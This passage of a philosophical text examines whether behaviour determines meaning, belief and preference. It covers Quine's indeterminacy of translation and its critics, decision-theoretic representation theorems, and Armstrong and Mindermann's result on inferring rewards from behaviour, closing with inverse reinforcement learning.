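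Whether Bennett's condition is compatible with the determination claim depends on what "mechanism" covers. He defines a mechanistic generalisation by kinds of input and movement, and two animals with the same dispositions will not differ in those. But if the number of mechanisms inside the animal also matters, as his reply to Davidson suggests, then two foxes could behave alike in every possible circumstance and only one of them have beliefs. This case would probably not trouble Bennett, since he finds it incredible that a single mechanism could produce all the fox's running, digging and keeping still.

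## Whether all behavioural evidence leaves meaning and thought undetermined

Liv gave up translating "orlu" as "ferry" after the stranger said "Orlu na" beside a ferry. Watching him for longer ruled out a wrong translation, but Quine argued that even a linguist who knew everything the speakers of a language were disposed to say and do could still translate it in several incompatible ways, and that no further fact would make one of these correct. This is the thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. If it is true, and if people believe what they sincerely say, then what they believe may often be unsettled too.

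### Translation manuals

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) starts from observation sentences such as "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit". A linguist can translate these most securely because their stimulus meaning (the conditions for assent and dissent) is the same for all speakers. She can test her guess about such a sentence by saying it herself when the situation recurs and checking whether speakers assent. This test depends on recognising assent, which Føllesdal thought already required intentional concepts.

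Most sentences are harder to translate than observation sentences, because people give the same answer to a sentence like "Men are mortal" whatever is going on around them. To translate such a sentence, the linguist takes the observation sentences she has already translated, divides them into words, guesses at an English equivalent for each word, and looks for the same words in other sentences. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. She ends up with a translation manual, which Lindström and Rabinowicz describe as a lexicon, a grammar, and rules for translating a complex expression from its parts and how they fit together. Because the rules apply repeatedly, a finite manual covers an unlimited number of sentences.

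The linguist wants to credit speakers with sensible beliefs and to keep their grammar simple. These aims can conflict, and Quine saw no fixed way to weigh one against the other. Two linguists might therefore produce translation manuals that fit the speakers' dispositions equally well, even though each linguist would reject translations the other's manual prescribes. One can test whether two manuals really conflict by translating a text with them in alternation, sentence by sentence. The resulting English will be coherent if the manuals differ only in style, but not if they are rivals in Quine's sense.

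In *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Gregory imagines two linguists who have worked on opposite sides of a village without knowing about each other. They meet at a campfire and talk to the same villager, each using his own translation manual, and the conversation goes well. Afterwards one thinks they discussed the villager's religious beliefs, and the other thinks they discussed particle physics. Gregory admits that he may be exaggerating. The second linguist's manual would probably have failed as soon as somebody started to pray. But Quine needed only some pair of conflicting manuals that would pass every test of this kind, even if they differed less dramatically.

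By 1992 Quine had also relaxed his view of how to test a translation manual. He no longer required the linguist and the speaker to share stimulus meanings, since no two people share sensory receptors. Davidson had suggested locating the stimulus in the nearest cause they share, such as the rabbit, but Quine thought shared situations were too vague for this purpose. Instead he judged a manual by whether conversation flows and negotiations succeed, so manuals can be better or worse but are seldom simply right or wrong.

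### What "gavagai" shows

In Quine's best-known example, a rabbit runs past and a villager says "Gavagai". A linguist translates this as "Rabbit", and further trials support her. But the trials don't establish that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might refer to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief periods in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so a villager would assent to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions whichever of these the word referred to.

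The linguist could try to settle the matter with another question. She points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the villager says yes, that seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai", because an ear and a foot are different parts. But she has to ask in the villager's language, and a rival linguist can translate the words for "is the same as" differently.

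| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| the words for sameness | is the same as | is part of the same animal as |
| what the villager agreed to | This rabbit is the same as that one. | This rabbit part is part of the same animal as that one. |

The villager's answer is correct on both translations. The second linguist would have to adjust plurals and numbers in a similar way, so that a villager who counts two gavagai is counting the animals that the parts belong to.

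Quine later pointed out that the "gavagai" example doesn't illustrate the indeterminacy of translation in the strong sense, although it had come to symbolise the thesis. "Gavagai" is an observation sentence, and the linguist can translate it as a whole with confidence. The reference of the word remains open, because different translations of the words in a sentence can offset one another and leave the translation of the whole sentence the same. Quine's more controversial thesis is that two good translation manuals can give incompatible translations of the same whole sentence, and that only their different translations of *other* sentences make up for this.

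Quine did not expect to find a real case of two conflicting translation manuals that both fit speakers' behaviour, because hardly anyone translates a language from scratch and nobody will do it successfully twice for the same language. But he thought Edwin Levy had constructed a plausible artificial case, based on Henri Poincaré's demonstration that the same measurements can be described in two ways. Either rigid bodies move about in an infinite space, or bodies shrink as they move away from the centre of a finite one. Suppose some villagers carry a measuring rod from the well to a distant pasture and make a remark about it. One manual translates the remark as "The rod is as long here as it was at the well". Another translates it as "The rod has shrunk by the usual amount for this distance from the well", and makes matching changes to everything else the villagers say about distance. Both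 manuals would fit whatever the villagers did with the rod.

Any sensible linguist would prefer the first manual, since the second implies that the villagers hold a peculiar theory about the well. Quine agreed that linguists should assume other people think as they do until the evidence suggests otherwise. He regarded this assumption as the linguist's own contribution, and concluded that "the radical translator is bound to impose about as much as he discovers".

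Gerald Massey's example is more sweeping. His second manual translates each sentence by one that amounts to its denial, exchanging "and" with "or" and "all" with "some", and it treats the villagers as denying whatever they volunteer. Suppose that a villager says something that the ordinary manual translates as "It is raining and it is cold". On Massey's manual, he is denying that it is either not raining or not cold. With $P$ for "it is raining" and $Q$ for "it is cold", the two are equivalent:

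$$\neg(\neg P \lor \neg Q) \;\equiv\; P \land Q$$

Quine objected that there is no reason to reverse the usual assumption that people accept what they volunteer. The example also does little to show that belief is indeterminate, because the two reversals cancel out and both linguists will conclude that the villager believes it is raining and cold.

Markus Werning also tried to refute Quine formally, using a theorem by Wilfrid Hodges about how an assignment of meanings to some expressions can extend to others. Kupffer replies in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?* that the theorem does not solve Quine's problem and that Werning's methods favour the indeterminacy thesis.

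### Indeterminacy and underdetermination

Physicists also face a choice between theories that fit the evidence. Lindström and Rabinowicz compare it to drawing a curve through a set of points. If the curve $f(x)$ passes through points at $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then so does

$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

for any number $c$, because the added term is zero at each of the points. One more measurement would distinguish $f$ from $g$. According to the thesis of underdetermination, however, even a theory that implied every true observation sentence in its field would have a rival that implied the same sentences and contradicted it.

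Most people would still say that at most one of the rival physical theories is true. A physicist may have chosen the wrong one and have no way of finding out. Quine thought that a linguist with a successful translation manual cannot be wrong in this way, because a theory of meaning has nothing to be right or wrong about except dispositions to observable behaviour. So translation is *indeterminate*, whereas physical theory is only *underdetermined*.

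This contrast may seem unfair, because if a physicist is entitled to regard the simplest adequate theory as true, a linguist seems equally entitled to regard the simplest adequate manual as correct. Quine answered that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to the underdetermination of physics. Even if we choose one physical theory, however arbitrarily, and describe the villagers completely in its terms, more than one manual will still fit their dispositions. This reply shows that we don't select a manual by choosing a physical theory, but it doesn't show that the physical facts leave meaning undetermined. Ingrid, who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the brain, would say that the full physical description includes the stored sentences, and that the correct manual is the one that matches them. To answer her, Quine needs his narrower claim that only dispositions are relevant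 to meaning.

Quine was also unsure how much of a realist to be about physics. At times he favoured an "ecumenical" attitude, on which two rival theories that fit all observations can both be true. Davidson had pointed out that such theories need not contradict each other. If one asserts a sentence that the other denies, we can treat the disputed theoretical term as two different terms. But if both theories can be true, the physicist's position is more like the translator's. Føllesdal opposed the ecumenical attitude, arguing that we can't set aside our standards of simplicity and explanation at will, because they belong to what Husserl called the *Lebenswelt*, the mass of things we take for granted. Someone with a different background might accept the rival theory, but we have to judge by our own standards. Quine mentioned Føllesdal's support for this "sectarian" attitude, but admitted that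 he himself had vacillated between the two.

The distinction also affects the determination claim. If translation is merely underdetermined, some further fact makes one manual correct. Two villagers who share all their dispositions might differ in that fact, and they would then be a counterexample to the claim. If translation is indeterminate, the same manuals are equally good for both villagers and nothing else could distinguish what they mean, so the claim survives. But it then guarantees only that anyone with Ruth's dispositions would be in the same unsettled state, whereas Omar wanted those dispositions to settle that she believes the footbridge is unsafe.

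### Quine's response to Brentano

Quine discusses Brentano's thesis in section 45 of *Word and Object*. Simpson points out in *Brentano y Quine* that Quine considers Chisholm's linguistic version, on which we cannot eliminate intentional vocabulary by explaining it in other terms. Quine accepts this and connects it with translation. If Liv reports that the stranger believes that a ferry is coming, she uses an English sentence to give the content of a belief he would express in his own language. If rival translation manuals would give her different English sentences, she can't determine from his dispositions which report to make.

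Quine concluded that taking reports of what people mean and think at face value commits us to facts about translation beyond people's dispositions. *The intentionality of observation* (1973) quotes his description of these translation relations as "somehow objectively valid though indeterminate in principle". He saw little scientific benefit in assuming that such relations exist.

Quine agreed with Brentano that intentional language is irreducible. Brentano's followers conclude that the mental needs a science of its own, whereas Quine concluded that a strict account of reality should describe only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms. Irreducibility supports neither view without a further assumption. Brentano's followers assume that sentences such as "Ruth believes the footbridge is unsafe" can state objective facts, and Quine assumes that physical language can express all objective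 facts.

Quine rejected intentional language, such as talk of beliefs, in strict science but kept it for everyday purposes, which is why he called section 45 "The double standard". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he did not dismiss such terms as meaningless, but thought that they did not deserve a place in an objective account of the world.

### Føllesdal's three arguments

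At Uppsala, Føllesdal presented three arguments, each meant to derive indeterminacy from Quine's empiricism. The one clearest in Quine's writings combines verificationism with holism. Quine took from Charles Peirce the view that the meaning of a sentence is the difference its truth or falsity would make to our experience, and from Pierre Duhem the view that theoretical sentences have consequences for experience only in groups.

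One of Quine's own examples shows how the two views work together. Willows at the water's edge lean over the water. This follows from three assumptions: willow roots mainly nourish their own side of the tree, roots get more nourishment from wetter ground, and nourishment makes branches grow. If we drop any one of them, the prediction no longer follows, and any way of dividing the credit for it among them would be arbitrary. If meaning is a matter of consequences for experience, as Peirce held, then no single assumption has a definite meaning for a translation to preserve. Lindström and Rabinowicz note that the argument still works if consequences for experience are only part of a sentence's meaning. Føllesdal himself did not accept the argument, because he doubted Peirce's theory of meaning.

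Føllesdal preferred an argument that starts by rejecting intensional entities, such as concepts and propositions. We are entitled to assume only the entities required by the best theory that explains all our evidence. He suggested that we can explain everything we experience without propositions, and compared theories about them to a backwater off the main river of science. If there were propositions, the correct translation manual would be the one that matched sentences expressing the same proposition, even if we could not tell which manual this was. Translation would then be merely underdetermined. Without propositions, nothing makes one manual correct and another incorrect if both fit the evidence.

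Føllesdal acknowledged that someone might call it a dogma that science has no use for propositions. A theory that included them might be simpler. Lindström and Rabinowicz added that even a theory without propositions might need the concept of sameness of meaning, if only to explain what translators do.

The argument from indeterminacy against meanings also risks being circular. Decock (2010), in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics*, reports that Quine first rejected meanings because of his views about logic, and that the indeterminacy of translation gave him a new argument against them in *Word and Object*. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine still held that indeterminacy makes propositions untenable as the meanings of sentences. But indeterminacy is an independent reason for rejecting propositions only if we can establish it without assuming that there are none.

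Føllesdal's remaining argument relies on the social nature of language. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, had opened his preface with the sentence "Language is a social art", and had argued that we learn it entirely from cues that other people can observe too. Føllesdal's version has two premises:

1. More than one translation manual is compatible with all the public evidence.
2. The public evidence includes every fact that is relevant to linguistic meaning.
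3. Therefore, nothing makes one of these manuals the correct one.

The first premise alone would establish only underdetermination. Føllesdal supported the second premise by arguing that words get their meaning from their role in a social institution, and that something hidden from everybody else cannot contribute to this role. Unlike the other two arguments, this one does not depend on verificationism, holism or the rejection of propositions.

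The argument also has a weaker conclusion, because its second premise is only about linguistic meaning. Suppose the villager with the measuring rod has the definite thought that the rod has stayed the same length. On this argument, "The rod has shrunk by the usual amount" could still be as good a translation of his *sentence* as its rival, even though it would be a false report of his *thought*. To conclude that his thought is also indeterminate, we would have to add that public evidence includes every fact relevant to thought, and the social nature of language gives us no reason to believe this.

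People often extend indeterminacy to belief by assuming that someone who sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it says. According to Darmstadter's *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, this is awkward because two manuals may translate the sentence into English sentences that differ in truth value, and we then have to ask which one the speaker believes. Quine doubted that this was a significant question. Føllesdal thought that the arguments from verificationism and from the rejection of propositions also ruled out the possibility that a translation fails to capture the speaker's thought, but that the argument from the social nature of language did not. Lindström and Rabinowicz were not convinced. They suggested that the first two arguments simply left out the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it, and that belief reports might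 be underdetermined rather than indeterminate.

### From public language to behaviourism

In *Offentlighet och obestämdhet hos språklig mening* ("Publicity and Indeterminacy of Linguistic Meaning"), Pagin (1995) questions whether the public nature of language can support a behaviourism strong enough for Quine's purposes. He grants that we know what other people mean by observing how they behave in publicly accessible situations. This implies that what a speaker means depends on her behaviour, but not that the dependence is the same for every speaker.

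To show this, Pagin imagines that Kalle and Eva have exactly the same dispositions to speak. Lars knows these dispositions as well as anybody could from observation, but he interprets a sentence one way when Kalle says it and another way when Eva does. The cause may be something innate in Lars, or something about Kalle and Eva that affects him without his noticing. Suppose his interpretations are almost always right. If reliability is enough for knowledge, Lars knows from observing Kalle and Eva what each of them means, although they mean different things.

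If there could be such a pair, the determination claim would be false for linguistic meaning even though meaning was public. Pagin does not insist that the case is plausible, and he accepts Quine's view that some natural difference between Kalle and Eva would have to underlie the difference in meaning. A follower of Quine could ask why this difference, which influences Lars, shouldn't count as part of the observable situation. Pagin replies that we have no principled way to list all the facts relevant to meaning. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have *proved* indeterminacy from the public nature of language, but it doesn't show that translation is determinate, and Pagin doesn't claim that it does.

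### Searle's objection

Searle's *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) uses Quine's indeterminacy thesis to argue against Quine's behaviourism. Searle argued that if behaviourism implies that there is no difference between meaning *rabbit* and meaning *rabbit stage*, it is false, because each of us knows from our own case that there is a difference. Quine agreed that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism but denied that this is absurd.

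Gregory quotes two of Searle's reasons. One is that nobody could understand the thesis if it were true, since understanding it requires recognising a difference between the English expressions "rabbit" and "rabbit stage". The other responds to Quine, who allowed that we could reinterpret English by translating it into the villagers' language with one manual and back with another, but held that in practice we take our own words at face value, so that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Searle replied that a consistent behaviourist isn't entitled to a face value that goes beyond behaviour, and that indeterminacy begins in our own language.

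A behaviourist can answer the first point. A woman who has watched one rabbit for an hour will say "one" if asked how many rabbits she has seen, but not if asked how many rabbit stages. So the two expressions differ in use within English, as Gregory maintains. He thinks Searle finds only his own disposition to take English at face value when he looks inward.

This explains why people would feel sure of what they mean even if Quine were right, but it doesn't show that Searle is mistaken. A perverse manual could also accommodate the woman's answers if it changed enough other words. Searle claims to know that he means rabbits, and he claims that no pattern of answers can settle this fact. Gregory assumes that meaning lies in the use of language, which Searle denies.

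Føllesdal distinguishes linguistic meaning from "meaning in the head", so he can answer Searle without disputing Searle's self-knowledge. Searle may know that he has rabbits in mind when he says "rabbit", but this private fact cannot help anyone choose between two manuals for translating English. The answer protects Quine's thesis about language but raises a problem for behaviourists about belief. If what Searle has in mind can be more definite than all the public evidence shows, his dispositions to behave may not settle the content of his thought.

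The answer is also unstable, because the more definite Føllesdal allows people's thoughts to be, the easier it is to suppose that those thoughts help make a translation correct. If linguistic meaning sums up what people generally mean, as Lindström and Rabinowicz suggested, the second premise of his social argument is false.

Quine could reply that what people have in mind may vary too much for a shared meaning to be a summary of it. In *Word and Object*, he compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with completely different twigs and branches inside. But whether what people have in mind varies this much is a question about people, and we cannot answer it by pointing out that language is social.

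### Whether Quine and Føllesdal changed their minds

Føllesdal returned to the subject in "Indeterminacy and Mental States", published in *Perspectives on Quine* (1990), where Quine responds to each contributor. By 1992 Quine had changed his view of belief reports, and in the preface to the revised *Pursuit of Truth* he credits Davidson and Føllesdal with encouraging the change.

Quine later treated a that-clause as a quotation. On this account, "Tom believes that Cicero denounced Catiline" relates Tom to the sentence "Cicero denounced Catiline". Replacing "Cicero" with "Tully" produces a different sentence, and Tom can stand in the belief relation to one without standing in it to the other. Belief reports read this way cause no trouble for the logic that Quine wanted science to use, and he described mental vocabulary as indispensable to the social sciences and everyday life. This position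 is much more favourable to mental vocabulary than section 45 of *Word and Object*, although he still held that mental terms do not connect fruitfully with the laws of natural science.

Quine continued to exclude reports that relate a believer directly to a thing. In his example, Ralph suspects a man he has seen lurking near a sensitive installation of being a spy. Ralph admires Bernard J. Ortcutt, a respected citizen, and doesn't realise that this is the same man. Quine knew of no adequate rule for deciding whether Ralph believes *of Ortcutt* that he is a spy. He recommended asking Ralph for more of his beliefs and reporting each one with a sentence.

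Quine did not retract the indeterminacy of translation, and his new account of belief reports is compatible with it. The sentence quoted in a belief report is in the reporter's language. A cat can believe "A mouse is in there" because this is what we would say if we imagined ourselves in the cat's state of mind. When two linguists report the belief of the villager with the rod, each will quote the English sentence given by her own translation manual. Quine's new account makes both reports grammatically acceptable but provides no basis for choosing between them.

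Føllesdal does not seem to have given up indeterminacy either, since he continued to tie linguistic meaning to public evidence under the slogan "Man Made Meaning".

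## What choices reveal about probabilities and preferences

Quine's linguist had to work from what people assented to, whereas decision theorists work from what people choose. They have proved that if someone's preferences obey certain rules, we can calculate from those preferences how strongly she holds her beliefs and how much she wants different outcomes. This is the most exact method known for inferring belief and desire from behaviour, but its results depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

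### Ramsey and Savage

How much Ruth will stake on rain depends on how likely she thinks rain is and how much she wants the prize. Frank Ramsey, whose method of joint definition answered the circularity objection, separated these two factors in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He began with an event whose probability we can establish before we know how much the person values anything.

1. Choose an event that Ruth does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin's landing heads. Offer her a concert ticket on heads and a book on tails, or the same prizes the other way round. If she would rather have the ticket than the book but doesn't mind which bet she gets, she gives heads a probability of 1/2.
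2. Use the coin to compare differences in value. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Enough comparisons of this kind give a scale of utility, meaning a number for how much she values each outcome.
3. Use the scale to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a bet that gives her A if it rains and C if it does not. Then

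$$P(\text{rain}) = \frac{u(B)-u(C)}{u(A)-u(C)}$$

If A is worth 10 to her, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0, her probability for rain is 0.6.

Bradley's *Ramsey's representation theorem* (2004) shows that the theorem's proof applies Otto Hölder's theory of measurement, which explains how comparisons of length can yield numbers for length. Bradley argues that Ramsey was solving the problem of measuring partial belief, and that his solution is in many ways still the best.

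In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities without needing a special coin. He considered acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and laid down axioms for preferences among them. One axiom is that a person can rank any two acts, and never prefers $f$ to $g$, $g$ to $h$ and $h$ to $f$. Another is that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome makes no difference to which act she prefers. A third is that if she prefers one outcome to another, she does so whichever state obtains. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all his axioms prefers acts with higher expected utility:

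$$f \succsim g \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

Here $P$ is a probability and $u$ is a utility. The zero and unit of $u$ are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. $P$ is unique, but only if the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. Under that condition, Savage's theorem seems to show that a person's choices settle her degrees of belief.

### A bet on rain

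Suppose that a bet pays $x$ pounds if it rains and $y$ pounds if it does not. Mira thinks that rain has a probability of 1/2. She values money twice as much when it rains, because she then needs taxis. Jonas thinks that rain has a probability of 2/3 and values money equally in both cases. They value the bet as follows:

$$\text{Mira:}\quad \tfrac12 \cdot 2x + \tfrac12 \cdot y = x + \tfrac{y}{2}$$

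$$\text{Jonas:}\quad \tfrac23 x + \tfrac13 y = \tfrac23\left(x + \tfrac{y}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying every value by 2/3 does not change their order, so Mira and Jonas rank all such bets the same way. Both would rather have £10 if it rains than £18 if it stays dry. Nobody could tell from these choices that Jonas expects rain and Mira does not.

The bets reveal only that a pound in the rain counts for twice as much as a pound in the dry, and each weight is the product of probability and value. Whatever probability $p$ someone gives to rain, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1, they would make the same choices if they valued money $2(1-p)/p$ times as much in the rain as in the dry.

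Mira does not violate Savage's axioms, since she prefers more money to less in any weather. (The theorem also requires much finer events, which we could provide by adding a spinner to the bets.) The axioms exclude someone who prefers an umbrella to a sunhat in the rain and the reverse in the sun, but not someone who has the same preferences in any weather and holds them more strongly in the rain. For Mira, the theorem gives a probability of 2/3, which is not what she believes.

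Robert Aumann put this difficulty to Savage in a letter in 1971. He described a man whose wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man could not enjoy money without her, so he prefers bets that pay if she lives. His bets therefore make him look more hopeful than he is.

One response is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ten pounds in the rain" and "ten pounds in the dry" would then be different outcomes, and each could have a fixed utility. But Savage's proof requires acts that give the same outcome in every state, including one that nobody can offer Mira, which gives her ten pounds in the rain even when it is not raining.

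We could also change the bets so that the prizes are paid next month. Mira's need for a taxi today would then no longer matter, and she would value the bets by $x/2 + y/2$. This would distinguish her from Jonas only if we can assume that next month's money is worth the same to her whatever the weather is today. If she looks forward to everything less after a dry day, her choices could again match his.

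Watching them learn does not help either. Suppose they see a barometer fall, and both know that it is three times as likely to fall before rain as before dry weather. Mira's probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and Jonas's from 2/3 to 6/7, but both now rank bets by $6x + y$.

### Ranking propositions

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, objected that gambles like Ramsey's require people to imagine a coin toss bringing about outcomes that they know it could not affect. In his own theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, people rank propositions by how much they would welcome learning that each is true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it might be true, weighted by their probabilities.

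This avoids the artificial gambles, but it makes probability less unique. Suppose a farmer thinks that rain and drought are equally likely, and that rain would be as good as drought would be bad. A second farmer could rank everything in the same way with different beliefs:

| | Probability of rain | Desirability of rain | Probability of drought | Desirability of drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One farmer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
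| The other farmer | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | −2 |

In both cases the average is zero, and rain is better than average and drought is worse. To construct such a pair in general, set the desirability $d$ of what is certain to be true at zero, choose a number $c$, and let

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(1 + c\,d(X)), \qquad d'(X) = \frac{d(X)}{1 + c\,d(X)}$$

The table uses $c = 1/2$. The product of probability and desirability stays the same for every proposition, so the averages are still correct. The new desirability also rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking doesn't change. The only requirement is that $1 + c\,d(X)$ is positive for every proposition. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, only $c = 0$ meets this requirement, so the probability is unique. But it would be strange if we could learn how likely a farmer thinks rain is only if there were no limit to how good or bad things could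 be for him.

The farmers disagree even about whether rain is more likely than drought. The decision theorist James Joyce recommends starting with two rankings of propositions, one by how much a person wants them to be true and one by how confident she is of them. If both rankings have enough structure, they determine her probabilities uniquely. But the confidence ranking is already a fact about belief, so this method no longer derives belief from preference alone.

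Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised a different doubt. He pointed out that the preferences that let us represent someone as having probabilities also let us represent her as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we can multiply her probability for each proposition by nine and add one, so that her degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. If she gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each, her degree of belief in each is 5.5. These add up to 11, but she is certain that it will either rain or not, and certainty is only 10 on this scale. We can still predict her choices if we say that she subtracts one from each degree of belief before using it to weigh outcomes. So her preferences don't show that her beliefs obey the laws of probability unless we assume that she maximises expected utility.

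*Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft by Edward Elliott, asks whether such alternatives describe a different psychology or the same one in different notation. Zynda's numbers look like different notation, because they put propositions in the same order as the probabilities do, and anyone can convert one set into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Mira and Jonas differ in more than notation, since Jonas thinks rain is more likely than not and Mira does not. The rain bet is therefore the more serious problem for anyone trying to infer people's beliefs from their choices.

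The theorems also apply only to people who satisfy the axioms. The students who preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller violated them, as do many other people. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg reject the widespread view that representation theorems show what degrees of belief and utilities are.

### Speech, simplicity and evidence

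The obvious way to tell Mira from Jonas is to ask them how likely rain is. She will say "fifty-fifty" and he will say "two in three". Giving these answers is also behaviour, so their dispositions differ after all, and Mira and Jonas are not a counterexample to the determination claim.

However, speech helps only if we treat it as sincere and not as another bet. Economists sometimes pay people for forecasts, using a rule under which honest reports should earn the most on average. Under one such rule, someone who reports a probability $q$ for rain receives $1-(1-q)^2$ pounds if it rains and $1-q^2$ pounds if it doesn't. Jonas does best by reporting 2/3. Mira does too, because she cares twice as much about being paid if it rains, so paying her makes her report less accurate.

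Choosing the simpler account, on which money has the same value to Mira and Jonas in any weather, gives the right answer for Jonas but the wrong one for Mira. Simplicity is a reasonable guide when we know nothing else, but people who need money more when it rains, for example to pay for taxis, are not rare.

Norms for belief are more useful. If Mira has just read a reliable forecast giving rain a probability of 1/2, then 1/2 is what she ought to believe, and by Lewis's principle of charity we should attribute that probability to her. We can then infer from her bets that money is worth more to her when it rains. This is a good way to interpret people, but it uses what she has read as well as what she chooses, and it relies on an assumption about how people respond to evidence. If Jonas has read the same forecast and not believed it, the method will attribute the wrong probability to him.

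### Planners and rewards

Savage's theorem assumes that the person chooses well by her own lights. Real people forget things, put things off and misjudge risks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn about someone's desires if we had to learn how rational she was at the same time. They use three terms:

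- A **policy** $\pi$ gives the action that a person takes in each state she could be in.
- A **reward** function $R$ gives a number between −1 and 1 for each action in each state. It stands for what she wants.
- A **planner** $p$ takes a reward function and produces a policy. It stands for all the ways, good and bad, in which she turns what she wants into what she does.

A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information. They then prove that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that, together with that reward function, is compatible with the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

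Suppose Ruth takes her umbrella when it is cloudy and leaves it at home when it is clear. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to anything else. At least three accounts fit her policy perfectly.

| Account | What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R_\pi$: to take the umbrella under clouds and leave it under a clear sky | She does what has the highest reward. |
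| Anti-rational | $-R_\pi$: to avoid doing either of these things | She does what has the lowest reward. |
| Indifferent | Nothing; every reward is 0 | She takes the umbrella under clouds and leaves it otherwise, whatever she wants. |

None of these accounts tells us much about Ruth. Even the rational one only relabels what she does as what she wants, and it doesn't mention staying dry. On a sensible account, she wants to stay dry and is fairly good at it, though she sometimes forgets. But any sensible account has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. If we reverse both what Ruth wants and the direction in which she pursues it, we get a woman who wants to be soaked and is fairly good at preventing it. Massey's perverse translation manual also made two reversals that cancelled out, but it left the villager's belief about the weather unchanged, whereas these reversals give Ruth the opposite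 desire.

Scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. Anyone who has a compatible pair $(p, R)$ can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward. Anyone who has the policy can get the indifferent account by adding the instruction "do this whatever the reward". Both steps need only short programs, so

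$$K(\text{indifferent account}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small. The inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the true one, so no account of Ruth is much simpler than the indifferent account. The same is true of the rational and anti-rational accounts in the table, which also take only a short program to construct from the policy.

A good theory of Ruth's mind could compress a great deal of information about her behaviour, but this would not give the true account a large advantage. The indifferent account could use the same theory to generate her behaviour and then add that she does not want anything.

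Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with only informal arguments, that sensible accounts are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these people has to include the size of this bias in each case. One could reject the conjecture and still accept their main conclusion, because the reversed version of the sensible account is about as simple as the original.

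The proof is limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true account of Ruth can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages that can express operations such as "reverse this" briefly. This is fair, since anyone who designed a language to favour the true account would have to know it already. They also consider measures of simplicity that count running time, and proposals to limit the complexity of the planner or the reward alone, and find that none of these excludes the absurd accounts.

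The mistake could matter to someone who wanted to help Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that if no reward function can be ruled out, every course of action risks a loss of at least half the greatest possible loss.

Looking inside the person might help, but what we find there also needs interpretation. In an example from their appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. If we could read the procedure by which Alice decides, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards. That would suggest that she wants the money, but only if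 we know that the part we take for an estimate of her chances really is one.

### What inverse reinforcement learning can identify

Much better results are possible once we assume how people choose. The attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it dates from a paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with a branch of economics that had been working on the same problem since the 1980s. Both fields usually assume that people are nearly rational. In a common model, the probability that a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

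$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total value she expects from the action, now and later, and $\sigma$ measures how noisy her choices look. Better actions are more likely, but she sometimes takes worse ones.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy in a given environment if and only if they differ only in two ways that do not affect choices there.

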